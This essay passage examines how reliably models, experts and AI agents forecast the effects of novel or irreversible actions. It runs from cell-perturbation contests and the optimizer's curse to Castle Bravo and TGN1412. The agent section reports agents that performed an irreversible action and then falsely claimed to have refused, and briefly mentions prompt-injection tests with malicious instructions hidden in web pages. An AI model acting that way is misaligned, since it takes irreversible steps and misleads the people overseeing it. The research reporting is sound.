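Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed this sensitivity to scale in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*. Their team scaled its predictions accordingly and came third. The Arc Institute points out that scaling alone was not enough to reach the top, because teams also had to identify the right genes. That seems fair, but a high score clearly didn't require a forecast of how large the effects would be. The utility would need one, because whether dissolved metal in the water is harmful depends on how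 much there is.

Traditional statistical methods did well in the contest. The winning team, from the company BioMap Research, found that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines, so it fed simple averages from the training data into its neural network. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a regression method from 1970 led the rankings for a while before finishing 15th. The organisers concluded that models did not yet consistently outperform naive baselines across all measures.

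### Familiar changes in unfamiliar cells

The next contest, described in Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), tested another kind of novelty. Entrants had to predict the effects of turning genes down in six cell lines, three for the leaderboard and three for the final ranking. They received measurements of the undisturbed cells and a list of genes. They got no training set, but they could use any outside data. The organisers also broadened the score to six measures because of what had happened the year before.

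DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results of the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge. A team from the sequencing company Illumina won with a score of 0.4399. Two independent researchers calling themselves FlowState combined public data from 128 studies and came second with 0.3348.

Most of the actions had already been tried in other cells. Of the 300 genes in the final test, 277 already appeared in public data from one widely used cell line, and 298 in data from two others. The top five teams all started from measured results in other cells and adjusted them to the new cells. The third-place team had its own foundation model, but it also corrected the model's output with data from existing experiments.

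The models' weak point was adjusting their predictions to the cell line. According to DeepTech, the Arc Institute examined the ten best models on the leaderboard and found that their predictions for the same gene in different cell lines had a similarity of between 0.77 and 0.89, while the measured effects had a similarity of only 0.55. The models had learned what cells have in common but underestimated how differently they react. David Burke, who advises the institute on AI, said that the models did not yet add much to what researchers could learn directly from another cell line's measurements.

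The winning model's forecasts also included many false positives. A typical perturbation in the leaderboard data significantly changed somewhere between 22 and 44 genes, but the model predicted about 500. Illumina's forecasts were clearly the best in the contest, but this figure is hard to reconcile with the company's description of them as "highly accurate" in its press release.

Li and colleagues found that no method generalised consistently across cell types. Results often carried over more easily between cells that resemble each other, but there were exceptions. In one dataset, the response to a bacterial toxin transferred well even between species, because immune cells have kept the same alarm reaction. In another, drug effects transferred badly between cell types that looked similar.

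CellGemma, a newer model from Google DeepMind, did better against the simplest baseline, the average response. *CellGemma* claims that the model beat this baseline in all 32 of the company's evaluations. The model recovered about 49% of the recoverable signal in the experiments, compared with about 33% for the average, according to *ИИ Google нашёл препараты, которые помогли уничтожить устойчивые опухолевые клетки* (2026), a Russian news report. These are the developer's own figures, and it would be good to see others confirm them.

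Researchers also used CellGemma's forecasts to look for drugs that would make thyroid tumour cells produce more of a surface protein, so that engineered immune cells could find and kill them. After more than a million simulations, they chose five drugs to test in the laboratory. One raised the protein in all three cell lines, and in two of those lines the immune cells then killed more of the tumour cells. Other drugs worked in only some of the lines. Judging how much the model contributed would require knowing how often randomly chosen drugs have the same effect.

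Even so, it is sensible to use an imperfect forecast this way. If four of the five candidates had failed, the search would still have succeeded, and the failures would have wasted only a few dishes of cells. The utility, however, is using its forecast to decide that an experiment on a whole town is safe, so a single failure could do serious harm.

### Forecasting what people will do

Social scientists have also compared forecasts with measured effects, and experts have a mixed record. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 treatments would affect effort in a dull task, pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes. Some treatments were payments and others were psychological nudges. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual experts. Highly cited researchers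 were no more accurate than the rest. Experts as a group did better than non-experts at predicting the sizes of the effects, but not at ranking the treatments.

The success of the average has a simple mathematical explanation. If $n$ people make forecasts $f_i$ with an average of $\bar{f}$, and the true result is $y$, then

$$(\bar{f} - y)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (f_i - \bar{f})^2.$$

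The error of the average forecast is the typical individual error minus the amount of disagreement among the forecasters. If two experts predict 1,900 and 2,100 key presses and the truth is 2,000, their average is exactly right. If they both predict 2,100, the average is off by 100, as each of them is. Averaging therefore helps when forecasters make different mistakes, but it can't correct a mistake they all make.

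Forecasters did much worse with a field experiment on exercise. Milkman and colleagues (2021), in *Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science*, tested 54 four-week programmes on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%. The best one offered small rewards for coming back after a missed workout. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best.

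The gym study's results were harder to predict than the key-pressing study's. In the key-pressing study, the experts knew how much effort people made at a few standard rates of pay, so they could place the new treatments on a known scale. The gym programmes were similar to one another, and small differences between their effects would be difficult to predict or measure. Still, choosing between plausible programmes in the real world is closer to what most decision makers have to do.

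Language models can make such forecasts too. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the answers of Americans in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as for forecasts by human participants. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so current models may do better.

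A model's training data may include reports of an experiment, in which case its forecast is partly recall. For studies that had not been published when GPT-4's training data ended, the correlation was 0.90, which makes simple recall an unlikely explanation. The training data may still have included similar experiments, but human experts have also read about such experiments, and a forecaster needs to generalise from old studies to new ones. The best protection against leakage is to collect forecasts before anyone outside has seen the results, as the Arc Institute did with its cells.

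As with genes, correlation doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size. A model that predicts every effect to be three times too large has the same correlation as one that gets every size right. Most of the treatments in these surveys were also short texts read on a screen. Their wording may have been new, but people have long used text to persuade each other.

### What an average score can hide

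Almost all of these tests involve new examples of a familiar kind of action. When a model predicts the effect of turning down a particular gene for the first time, its training data usually include hundreds of other genes turned down by the same method. The gym programmes were new ways of encouraging exercise, which gyms routinely do. The additive, by contrast, is a new kind of action for the utility. Forecasts got worse as the tests moved further from the data, for example from pairs with two known genes to pairs with none, so the record on familiar kinds of action probably overstates how well models can predict the effects of a new kind.

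The tests also average over many interventions, most of them mild, so a forecaster can score well while missing the rare harmful ones. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 water treatments do harm by dissolving the crust in old mains. A forecaster who always predicts no harm is right 99.5% of the time. A second forecaster, who catches all five but also raises 20 false alarms, is right only 98% of the time but would be more useful to a town.

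Li and colleagues found that models predicted the direction of changes more easily when perturbations were larger. But foundation models shifted their forecasts towards the average after they were adapted to a dataset, and they underestimated the combined effect of pairs of genes that amplified each other. DeepTech reports that scores in the 2026 contest were noticeably lower for a line of brain tumour cells in which the typical perturbation changed 102 genes, compared with 25 and 32 in the other two lines. The worst outcomes may be missing from the data, because a cell that dies and breaks up before the measurement has no RNA left to count.

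Even a flawless record of predictions would not rule out a substantial risk of disaster. A model that fails on 1% of actions still has about a 5% chance of getting 300 forecasts in a row right. So 300 straight successes make a failure rate above 1% unlikely for actions of the same kind, but they are far too few to support a claim that the chance of a mass poisoning is one in a billion.

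## Experiments with agents that simulate before they act

In the tests on cells, the researchers chose the interventions before they saw any forecasts. A planning agent instead forecasts the effect of every action on its list, then takes the action with the best forecast. An action can rank first because it is good or because its forecast is too high, so the top forecast is usually less trustworthy than the rest.

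### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Suppose action $i$ has a true value $v_i$ and a forecast $f_i = v_i + e_i$, where each error $e_i$ averages zero. The agent takes the action $i^*$ with the highest forecast. If $b$ is the action that is really best, then $f_{i^*}$ is never below $f_b$, and so

$$E[f_{i^*}] \;\ge\; E[f_b] = v_b \;\ge\; E[v_{i^*}].$$

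On average, the forecast for the chosen action is at least as high as the action's true value, even though no single forecast is biased. It is higher if errors sometimes rank a worse action first.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose every action is really worth 0 and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of actions compared | Average of the best forecast |
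|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

An agent that picks the action with the highest forecast from ten worthless ones will expect a gain of about 1.5 standard deviations of its forecast error, and one that picks from a hundred will expect about 2.5. Google DeepMind picked five candidates in its search for tumour drugs after more than a million simulations, so the forecasts for those five were very likely too optimistic.

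The curse is weaker if one action is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three options with evenly spaced true values. With a gap of one standard deviation, the best option has the highest forecast 73% of the time, and the chosen option falls short of its forecast by 0.54 on average. With a gap of three, these figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave the shortfall for a gap of one as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

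The curse also makes an agent favour novel actions. Suppose five familiar actions have forecast errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, five novel ones have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and all ten are really worth 0. The agent will pick a novel action about 92% of the time, because the largest overestimate is usually among the novel forecasts. Even if each familiar action is really worth 0.5 and each novel one 0, it will pick a novel action about 73% of the time.

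Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The agent starts with a view of what such actions are usually worth and pulls each forecast towards it, more strongly if the forecast is less reliable. If actions are worth $\mu$ on average with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the forecast error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the corrected forecast is

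$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(f - \mu).$$

With $\mu = 0$ and $\tau = 0.5$, a forecast of 1.2 for a novel action shrinks to 0.24, while a forecast of 0.3 for a familiar action shrinks only to 0.26, so the agent picks the familiar action. This result depends on the agent using an error estimate for novel actions that is five times as large as the one for familiar actions. If it assumes an error of 0.2 for both, it shrinks both forecasts by the same proportion and picks the novel action. The water utility's agent has this problem because its simulation gives narrow error bars for the additive.

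### Planners that exploit their models

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which policy, or rule for choosing actions, to follow. In the model-based version, it also learns a model of its environment from recorded experience, then looks for a policy that earns a high reward in the model. This saves many real trials, but it can mean comparing an enormous number of plans. Four possible moves at each of ten steps give more than a million. The model's errors on these plans are not independent, since many plans share steps, so the table above doesn't apply directly, but a search of that size has many chances to run into a mistake in the model.

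*RENEW* (2026) describes model exploitation, in which a policy finds transitions that the model gets wrong and uses them to collect high rewards that don't exist in the real environment. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives an example from a planner trained inside a learned model of a robot arm that moves a cube. In some failed runs, the arm closed its gripper beside the cube, but the model had predicted that the cube would "magically" attach to the arm. A better search algorithm can't fix this, since it would only find the imaginary grasp faster.

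High accuracy on past data isn't enough protection. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes this point about choosing policies from data in general: even a highly accurate model has some errors, and optimization can favor policies that benefit from those errors.

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers developed remedies based on uncertainty. A common way to estimate it is an ensemble, which is a group of models trained separately on the same data. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree where data are scarce. According to *Beyond Conservatism* (2026), a method called MOReL discouraged policies from entering uncertain regions, and another called MOPO subtracted a penalty for uncertainty. In MOPO's case the planner maximises

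$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a),$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, $u$ is the estimated uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. Apply this to the two actions from before, with forecasts of 1.2 and 0.3 and uncertainties of 1 and 0.2. If $\lambda = 1$, the novel action still wins, by 0.2 to 0.1. If $\lambda = 2$, it loses, by −0.8 to −0.1. Someone has to choose $\lambda$, and a very high value stops the agent from trying anything new.

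The penalty works only if $u$ is large where the model is wrong, and $u$ won't be large there if every model in the ensemble treats the pipe walls as inert.

Recent theory suggests that better models won't remove the problem completely. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) > J_{\text{real}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{model}}(\pi') > J_{\text{model}}(\pi),$$

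where $J$ is the average total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The paper proves that on large sets of policies this is essentially unavoidable. For example, suppose the agent can use any policy, including ones that change over time. Then a model that doesn't rank all policies exactly as reality does must get at least one pair the wrong way round, leaving aside trivial cases where every policy is worth the same. Restricting the agent to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either.

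This is less serious than it sounds, because an inversion between two nearly equal policies does little harm, and the theorem doesn't establish how much worse the wrongly preferred policy is or whether a planner would ever choose it. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the agent can avoid exploitation, under a relaxed definition of the term.

Practical results fit this milder reading. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards over 30 test episodes of a task where a two-link pendulum has to swing itself upright. The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that the agent looked only a short way ahead and made a new plan after every step. Replanning limits the damage from a bad forecast if the next step can still make up for it.

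The researchers with the robot arm repaired their model instead. They ran the planner, trained the model on its failures and then retrained the planner. In the harder setting, this raised the success rate from 83.4% to 88.6% with one type of model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. They say it remains an open question when exploitation will recur. *MLE-World* (2026) trains a model to predict the outcome of machine-learning experiments, and it also keeps failed runs in its training data. A model trained only on clean runs is least accurate on programs with bugs, which the search most needs to avoid.

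### A robot with a consequence engine

A much simpler agent shows what can go wrong even if the forecasts are fairly good. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gave a small wheeled robot, called A, a simulation of itself, its surroundings and the other robots nearby. They call this a consequence engine. It works in a loop:

1. A tracking system supplies the positions and headings of all the robots.
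2. The engine simulates about 30 actions that A could take next, each for ten seconds into the future.
3. It rates the danger of each predicted outcome, for A and for everyone else.
4. A rule compares these ratings and passes its preferences to A's ordinary controller.
5. Half a second later, everything starts again from the new positions.

The simulation runs about 600 times faster than real time, so 30 ten-second futures take half a second. Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* explains that the engine runs alongside the robot's controller and blocks actions it rates as bad, but doesn't drive the robot itself.

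Winfield and his colleagues illustrate the rule with a person walking towards a hole. Danger runs from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes the action that is safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person, which here means moving ahead and to the right and bumping into them.

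In the first trial, A was alone and steered around a virtual hole every time. The second trial added a robot called H as a stand-in for the person. H couldn't detect the hole and drove straight at it. In every run, A left its route and got in H's way, which set off H's collision avoidance and turned H aside.

In the third trial, two stand-ins headed for the hole at once, starting from the same distance. A rescued at least one of them in about 58% of 33 runs, and both in 9%. In the runs where it rescued neither, A turned towards one, then towards the other, until it was too late for both. *On internal models, part 2* (Winfield, 2014) describes one such run as showing "really great dithering". The successes came from noise. The robots never started in exactly the same place or at the same moment, so the engine sometimes detected one danger slightly earlier, and A had already committed to that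 rescue when it detected the other.

A had correctly predicted that both robots would fall in, so the dithering wasn't a failure of prediction. It probably had more to do with the half-second restart, which keeps no memory of the previous choice. The same restart made the predictions good enough in the earlier trials. The engine wrongly assumed that H would travel in a perfectly straight line, but new positions twice a second corrected the error before it mattered. A rule that keeps A to its first choice would stop the dithering. Winfield and his colleagues could have added a rule for choosing between the two robots, but left it out because they thought the choice should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones.

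The arena leaves out nearly everything that makes an unprecedented action hard to forecast. The researchers programmed the world model in advance, and they note that A can't respond to changes in its environment. The hole is the only hazard, and the simulation includes its position. If the arena had contained a second hole that was missing from the simulation, A could have pushed H into it while rating the manoeuvre as safe.

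### Language models that predict before they click

Language-model agents now use websites and computers for people, and many are designed to predict the effects of an action before taking it. In *RLVR-World* (2025), one model proposes several actions on a web page, a second predicts the result of each, and a third scores the predicted results against the task. The agent takes the action with the highest score. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (2026) traces this approach to two earlier systems, WMA and WebDreamer. An agent can also use a forecast to screen an action it has already proposed. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes these two uses and notes that the computation needed rises very quickly as the agent looks further ahead, because the number of possible futures grows exponentially.

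Choosing the highest score exposes an agent to the optimizer's curse twice, since both the prediction and the scoring can be too favourable.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained a language model to predict how a computer terminal would respond to commands, and the model's accuracy rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. In one case, the trained model predicted that a planned change to a mail server's settings wouldn't work, because the server rejects unknown recipients before it reads those settings. The model changed a different setting instead. Errors still add up over a long plan. If each prediction had an independent 78.3% chance of being right, ten predictions would all be right only about 9% of the time.

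A model could also predict the response to an action perfectly and miss the action's effect. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) mentions that deleting a file can change the state of a computer without producing any informative output.

#### How much harm a forecast prevents

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, tested whether such forecasts prevent harm. They worried about actions that look reasonable now but cause trouble later. For instance, an agent setting up a project might change the computer's own version of Python, which gets the code running but breaks other software that depends on the old version. SafePred gives a language model the current screen, a proposed action and a list of written safety policies. The model predicts the action's immediate and long-term consequences and checks them against the policies. If it finds a violation, the agent gets an explanation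 and has to revise its action and, if necessary, its plan.

The agent ran on GPT-4o, an old model by then. On OS-Harm, a set of desktop tasks, it complied with the safety policies in 87% of tasks without protection, 95% with a plain safety instruction in the prompt, and 99% with SafePred. On WASP, where malicious instructions are hidden in web pages, SafePred raised compliance from 54.8% to 97.6%. A guardrail that judges actions without forecasting their consequences reached 92.9%. SafePred also helped the agent finish more tasks, which neither of the simple rule-based prompts did overall.

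These are good results, but most of the gain came from immediate dangers, for which forecasting matters least. The percentages for OS-Harm are consistent with 56 short-term and 44 long-term tasks. The unprotected agent already complied on 41 of the 44 long-term tasks, so SafePred could prevent at most three violations there. Chen and colleagues report that the agent with SafePred completed 35% of the long-term tasks, compared with 22.7% for the unprotected agent. But 35% is also their figure for all 100 tasks, and 24 of those 35 successes were on short-term tasks. That leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25%, one more than the unprotected agent completed. A language model also judged whether the agent had complied and, on OS-Harm, whether it had succeeded.

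In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four agent models on digital office work and simulated household chores. They ran the models without forecasts, with forecasts as optional advice, and with forecasts that could block an action. In the table, the office score measures how well the agent stayed within its permitted tools, data and information flows. The household figure is the share of runs in which the agent was confirmed to have completed the task safely.

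| Agent model | Office score, no forecasts | Office score, blocking forecasts | Safe household runs, no forecasts | Safe household runs, blocking forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

Letting forecasts block actions made all four agents safer at office work, but only one safer at household chores. GLM's office safety score rose by ten points, while its task completion fell by eight. The agents also used about six times as many tokens on office tasks and three times as many on chores.

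Optional forecasts helped little. The agents asked for one in 25% to 47% of runs in the office tasks and in at most 16% in the household tasks. When they asked, they often changed their action, but the new action was seldom safer.

To test whether the content of the forecasts mattered, Zhao and colleagues replaced the feedback to the Qwen agent with irrelevant text. Its office safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the forecasts, the safety score reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done breaks few rules, so a higher safety score doesn't show that the agent foresaw anything unless it also keeps finishing its work.

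They also replaced the forecast with a real test, running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. Checking one action at a time didn't prevent violations later in the task.

#### Having a good simulator and using it badly

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, removed prediction error by letting nine models try out actions in an exact copy of the environment before acting for real. The four tasks included pushing boxes around a grid, finding a way through rooms and moving objects with a robot arm. With this simulator, average success fell for six models, stayed the same for one, and rose slightly for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. When the researchers forced the models to simulate before acting, the results got worse.

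Some models hardly used the simulator, while Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every task and lost eight percentage points. One common failure was a loop in which a model kept revising its plan without making progress, much as Winfield's robot did in front of the hole. Runs with more simulation tended to be less successful, though this may partly be because models simulate more on hard tasks.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may well use a simulator better, especially since only the strongest models in the test gained from one. But the study by Zhao and colleagues used much more recent models and also found that agents ignored or misread some forecasts. In one trace, an agent went ahead without further checks after getting a forecast of zero risk.

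*Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) uses predictions in a way that seems more promising. Before any action that would change something, the agent predicts the intended effect and lists specific ways the prediction could be wrong. It checks each one against what it has already seen or by taking read-only actions, and it acts only if none turns out to be true. On difficult tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, this raised the success rate by 14.9 percentage points over the strongest alternative when the underlying model could reason at length first, and by 25.2 points when it couldn't.

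This method is useful because it gets new evidence from the environment instead of another prediction from the same model, as the utility would if it dosed an isolated length of old main. The agent still has to identify what might go wrong, and there has to be a harmless way to test for it.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The gains in these experiments come from familiar kinds of action, such as clicking a button, editing a file or moving a cup. Only the details are new, and language models are trained on a vast amount of text about computers and kitchens. The researchers can also reset the environment after every run. None of these studies separately measures how well an agent predicts the effects of an unprecedented action, or whether simulating first prevents irreversible harm from one, so the utility can't use their results as a success rate for the additive.

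Some findings suggest that performance would be worse. Zhao and colleagues found that models became less reliable at spotting risks further into the future, even where their overall accuracy held up, and irreversible damage often takes time to appear. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents know when not to act, some agents carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. The paper gives the example of a request to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. A sensible agent would check that the seat is available before cancelling, which doesn't require a deep model of the world.

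Engineers have started to build caution about irreversible actions into the software around the agent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a guard called POLAR that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. It also describes the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, which lets providers label their tools as read-only or destructive. The labels are only advisory and depend on someone already knowing what the tool does. The utility's dosing valve, for example, would probably still carry the label it got for chlorine.

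## Case histories and long-run records

In the agent experiments, researchers could reset the environment after a bad forecast, but nobody can undo a nuclear test or the first human dose of a drug. The four forecasts below were all made before irreversible actions like these, and three failed while one held.

### Castle Bravo, 1954

Castle Bravo, the first American test of a solid-fuel hydrogen bomb, yielded 15 megatons against a forecast of 6. Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference site, gives the forecast range as 4 to 8 megatons. The forecast came from calculations of how the bomb's materials would behave and how neutrons would react with its fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen.

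The usual explanation, which Ord and colleagues also gave, is that the designers treated lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, as inert. But a fast neutron can split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and tritium is an excellent fusion fuel. This explanation sounds plausible because physicists knew very little about the reaction at the time. Their estimate of how readily it happens rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

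Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say that the explanation is false. Both work at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The laboratory's modern codes show that lithium-7 reactions did not contribute much to Bravo's yield, and a colleague at the rival laboratory in Livermore got similar results with different codes. Bates and Chadwick can only speculate that the equations describing the materials under extreme pressure may have been wrong, and they think the full reason may never be known.

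The other tests in the Castle series give some support to their view. The table shows Nuclear Weapon Archive's figures in megatons, with the forecast ranges in brackets.

| Test | Forecast before Bravo | Forecast after Bravo | Actual yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 (4–8) | | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 |
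| Yankee | | 9.5 (7.5–15) | 13.5 |
| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 |

The Union bomb yielded about twice its original forecast, even though the lithium in its fuel was 95% lithium-6, with hardly any lithium-7. Something other than lithium-7 must therefore have thrown off at least that forecast. Lithium-7 may have mattered more in Romeo, which used natural lithium, more than 90% of it lithium-7, and exceeded its forecast by the largest factor.

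Of the five bombs in the series with a forecast from before Bravo, four had yields outside the forecast range. After Bravo the forecasters raised their estimates and widened most of the ranges, and four of the next five yields fell inside. The exception was Koon, which failed because of a design flaw just after the forecasters had raised its estimate by half.

If the lithium-7 story were true, the error in Bravo's predicted yield would clearly be structural, because the model left out a reaction. If the cause was instead a faulty equation for the materials, the equation could have had the wrong form or just a wrong number. Seventy years later, physicists still can't say whether the error was structural or numerical.

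Predicting the fallout was a separate failure. Planners expected the line of heaviest fallout to pass no closer than 45 miles to Rongelap, the nearest inhabited atoll, according to Kunkle and Ristvet. An aircraft later found the worst contamination about where the planners had predicted it. But the explosion also threw a great mass of debris into the stratosphere. Fine dust can stay there for months, as it did after Krakatoa erupted in 1883. This debris came down unexpectedly soon, and Kunkle and Ristvet consider that the key to the contamination. Nuclear Weapon Archive puts more of the blame on poor weather forecasting and the decision not to evacuate anyone beforehand. The people on Rongelap received about 175 rads, enough to cause radiation sickness, and one of the 23 crewmen on a Japanese fishing boat died.

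There is little sign that anyone foresaw the yield. *Operation Castle*, on the hobby site Sonicbomb, says the physicist Carson Mark speculated that the bomb might exceed its forecast by up to 20%. That would have been about 7 megatons, still inside the official range.

In June 1953 a naval officer, Elbert Pate, warned in an official report that large explosions might set off typhoons. Other scientists criticised his reasoning, and the general in charge withdrew the report that December. Kunkle and Ristvet agree with the critics, because time-lapse photographs of two large explosions in 1952 show no significant effect on the weather.

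### TGN1412, 2006

TGN1412 was an antibody developed to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It activates the immune system's T cells very strongly by binding to CD28, a protein on them. The developers expected it to multiply regulatory T cells, which calm the immune system. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* explains that this expectation came from results in laboratory mice, and that tests in monkeys had shown no signs of harm. The first human dose was one five-hundredth of the dose that appeared safe in monkeys.

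On 13 March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received the drug at about the same time. They began to react within minutes, as their T cells released large amounts of cytokines, the signalling molecules that drive inflammation. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that all six were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours. All survived, some with permanent injuries.

The error was structural, because the developers treated monkeys as a stand-in for humans, but the monkeys' effector memory T cells, the type that caused the damage in humans, lack CD28. Dividing the dose by 500 protects against a response that is somewhat stronger in people than in monkeys, but it can't be relied on when monkeys lack the response altogether. Researchers took six years to work out the science, and the difference in CD28 may not be the full explanation. *Living in LALA land* adds that the antibody had to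 attach to other cells through its stem, and that researchers seem to have underestimated this step.

In 2006, scientists did not know the specific difference between the species, but they already knew that molecules of this kind could make T cells release inflammatory cytokines. *TGN1412*, a review of the case, notes that the monkeys had released low levels of cytokines, which should have prompted more caution, and that the developers had done too few laboratory tests on human cells. The warning sign in the monkeys is easier to recognize in hindsight, since many safe drugs presumably also produce small oddities in animals.

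### Starfish Prime, 1962

On 9 July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The country had set off nuclear weapons at high altitude in 1958, but never one this large at such a height. Scientists expected an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy that can induce currents in wires. They also expected the Earth's magnetic field to trap some of the electrons from the explosion. Their models rested on little data, because James Van Allen had discovered the natural radiation belts only four years earlier. Smithsonian Magazine's *Going Nuclear Over the Pacific* describes knowledge of radiation in space at the time as fragmentary.

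The pulse was far larger than expected, according to Discover's *The 50th anniversary of Starfish Prime*. It blew out hundreds of streetlights in Hawaii and disrupted telephones. The trapped electrons formed an artificial radiation belt, which National Geographic's *Why the US once set off a nuclear bomb in space* describes as stronger and longer-lasting than scientists had predicted. The belt lasted at least ten years. The American Physical Society reports that at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit were damaged. Telstar 1, the first satellite to relay live television, was also damaged, although it went into orbit the day after the explosion.

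Scientists had therefore raised both dangers beforehand but underestimated them. An underestimate can come from a wrong number or a missing process, and it can do as much damage as an effect that nobody thought of. If the water utility's agent knew that the additive released metals from the pipe walls but underestimated the amount by a factor of a hundred, it would still open the valve.

### The atmosphere at Trinity, 1945

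In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread around the world. His colleague Hans Bethe estimated that this was very unlikely. In *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Bethe could not rule it out completely.

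Teller and two co-authors wrote up the argument in 1946, a year after the first bomb test, known as Trinity. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The most dangerous reaction in air is the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei, which releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts.
2. Assume that nuclei fuse about as often as their size would allow, and that all of this energy stays in the air as heat.
3. Hot electrons emit X-rays. Air is transparent to them, so their energy escapes.
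4. Divide the rate of loss by the rate of production. If this safety factor stays above 1, the reaction dies out.

The factor stayed above 1 at every temperature considered, although it fell to about 1.6 at the highest, around 100 billion degrees. A bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees.

The atmosphere did not ignite, but survival alone is weak evidence, as it was for vacuum decay. Measurements at Oak Ridge in the 1950s are better evidence. They showed that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Teller and his co-authors had assumed, so the true safety margin was larger than they had calculated.

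The same physicists were much worse at predicting the size of the explosion. George Kistiakowsky expected about 1 kiloton and watched in the open from five miles away. The bomb yielded 18.6 kilotons, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). Isidor Rabi won the scientists' betting pool with a guess of 18. *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* (2022) reports that he chose the middle of the widest gap between the other bets.

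The ignition question was easier than predicting a yield in one important way, because the physicists needed only a limit rather than the right number. An error in either direction would make a yield prediction wrong, but for ignition they could replace every doubtful quantity with a value that exaggerated the danger. This method protects against parameter errors, but only against those structural errors that the analyst can imagine. The 1946 report noted that the air might burn in some more complicated way that its analysis did not cover.

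Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly said later that the calculated chance of catastrophe was slightly below three in a million. Kent finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. The surviving argument compares energy gains with energy losses and gives no probability.

### Why cases can't supply a rate

Three failures in four cases don't imply a failure rate of 75%. Nectar, fired ten weeks after Bravo, came within about 6% of its original forecast, but hardly anyone has heard of it. Suppose that 1,000 first attempts include 10 failures, and that historians write books about all 10 failures and 5 of the successes. Anyone who relied on the 15 books would put the failure rate at 67%, when it is 1%.

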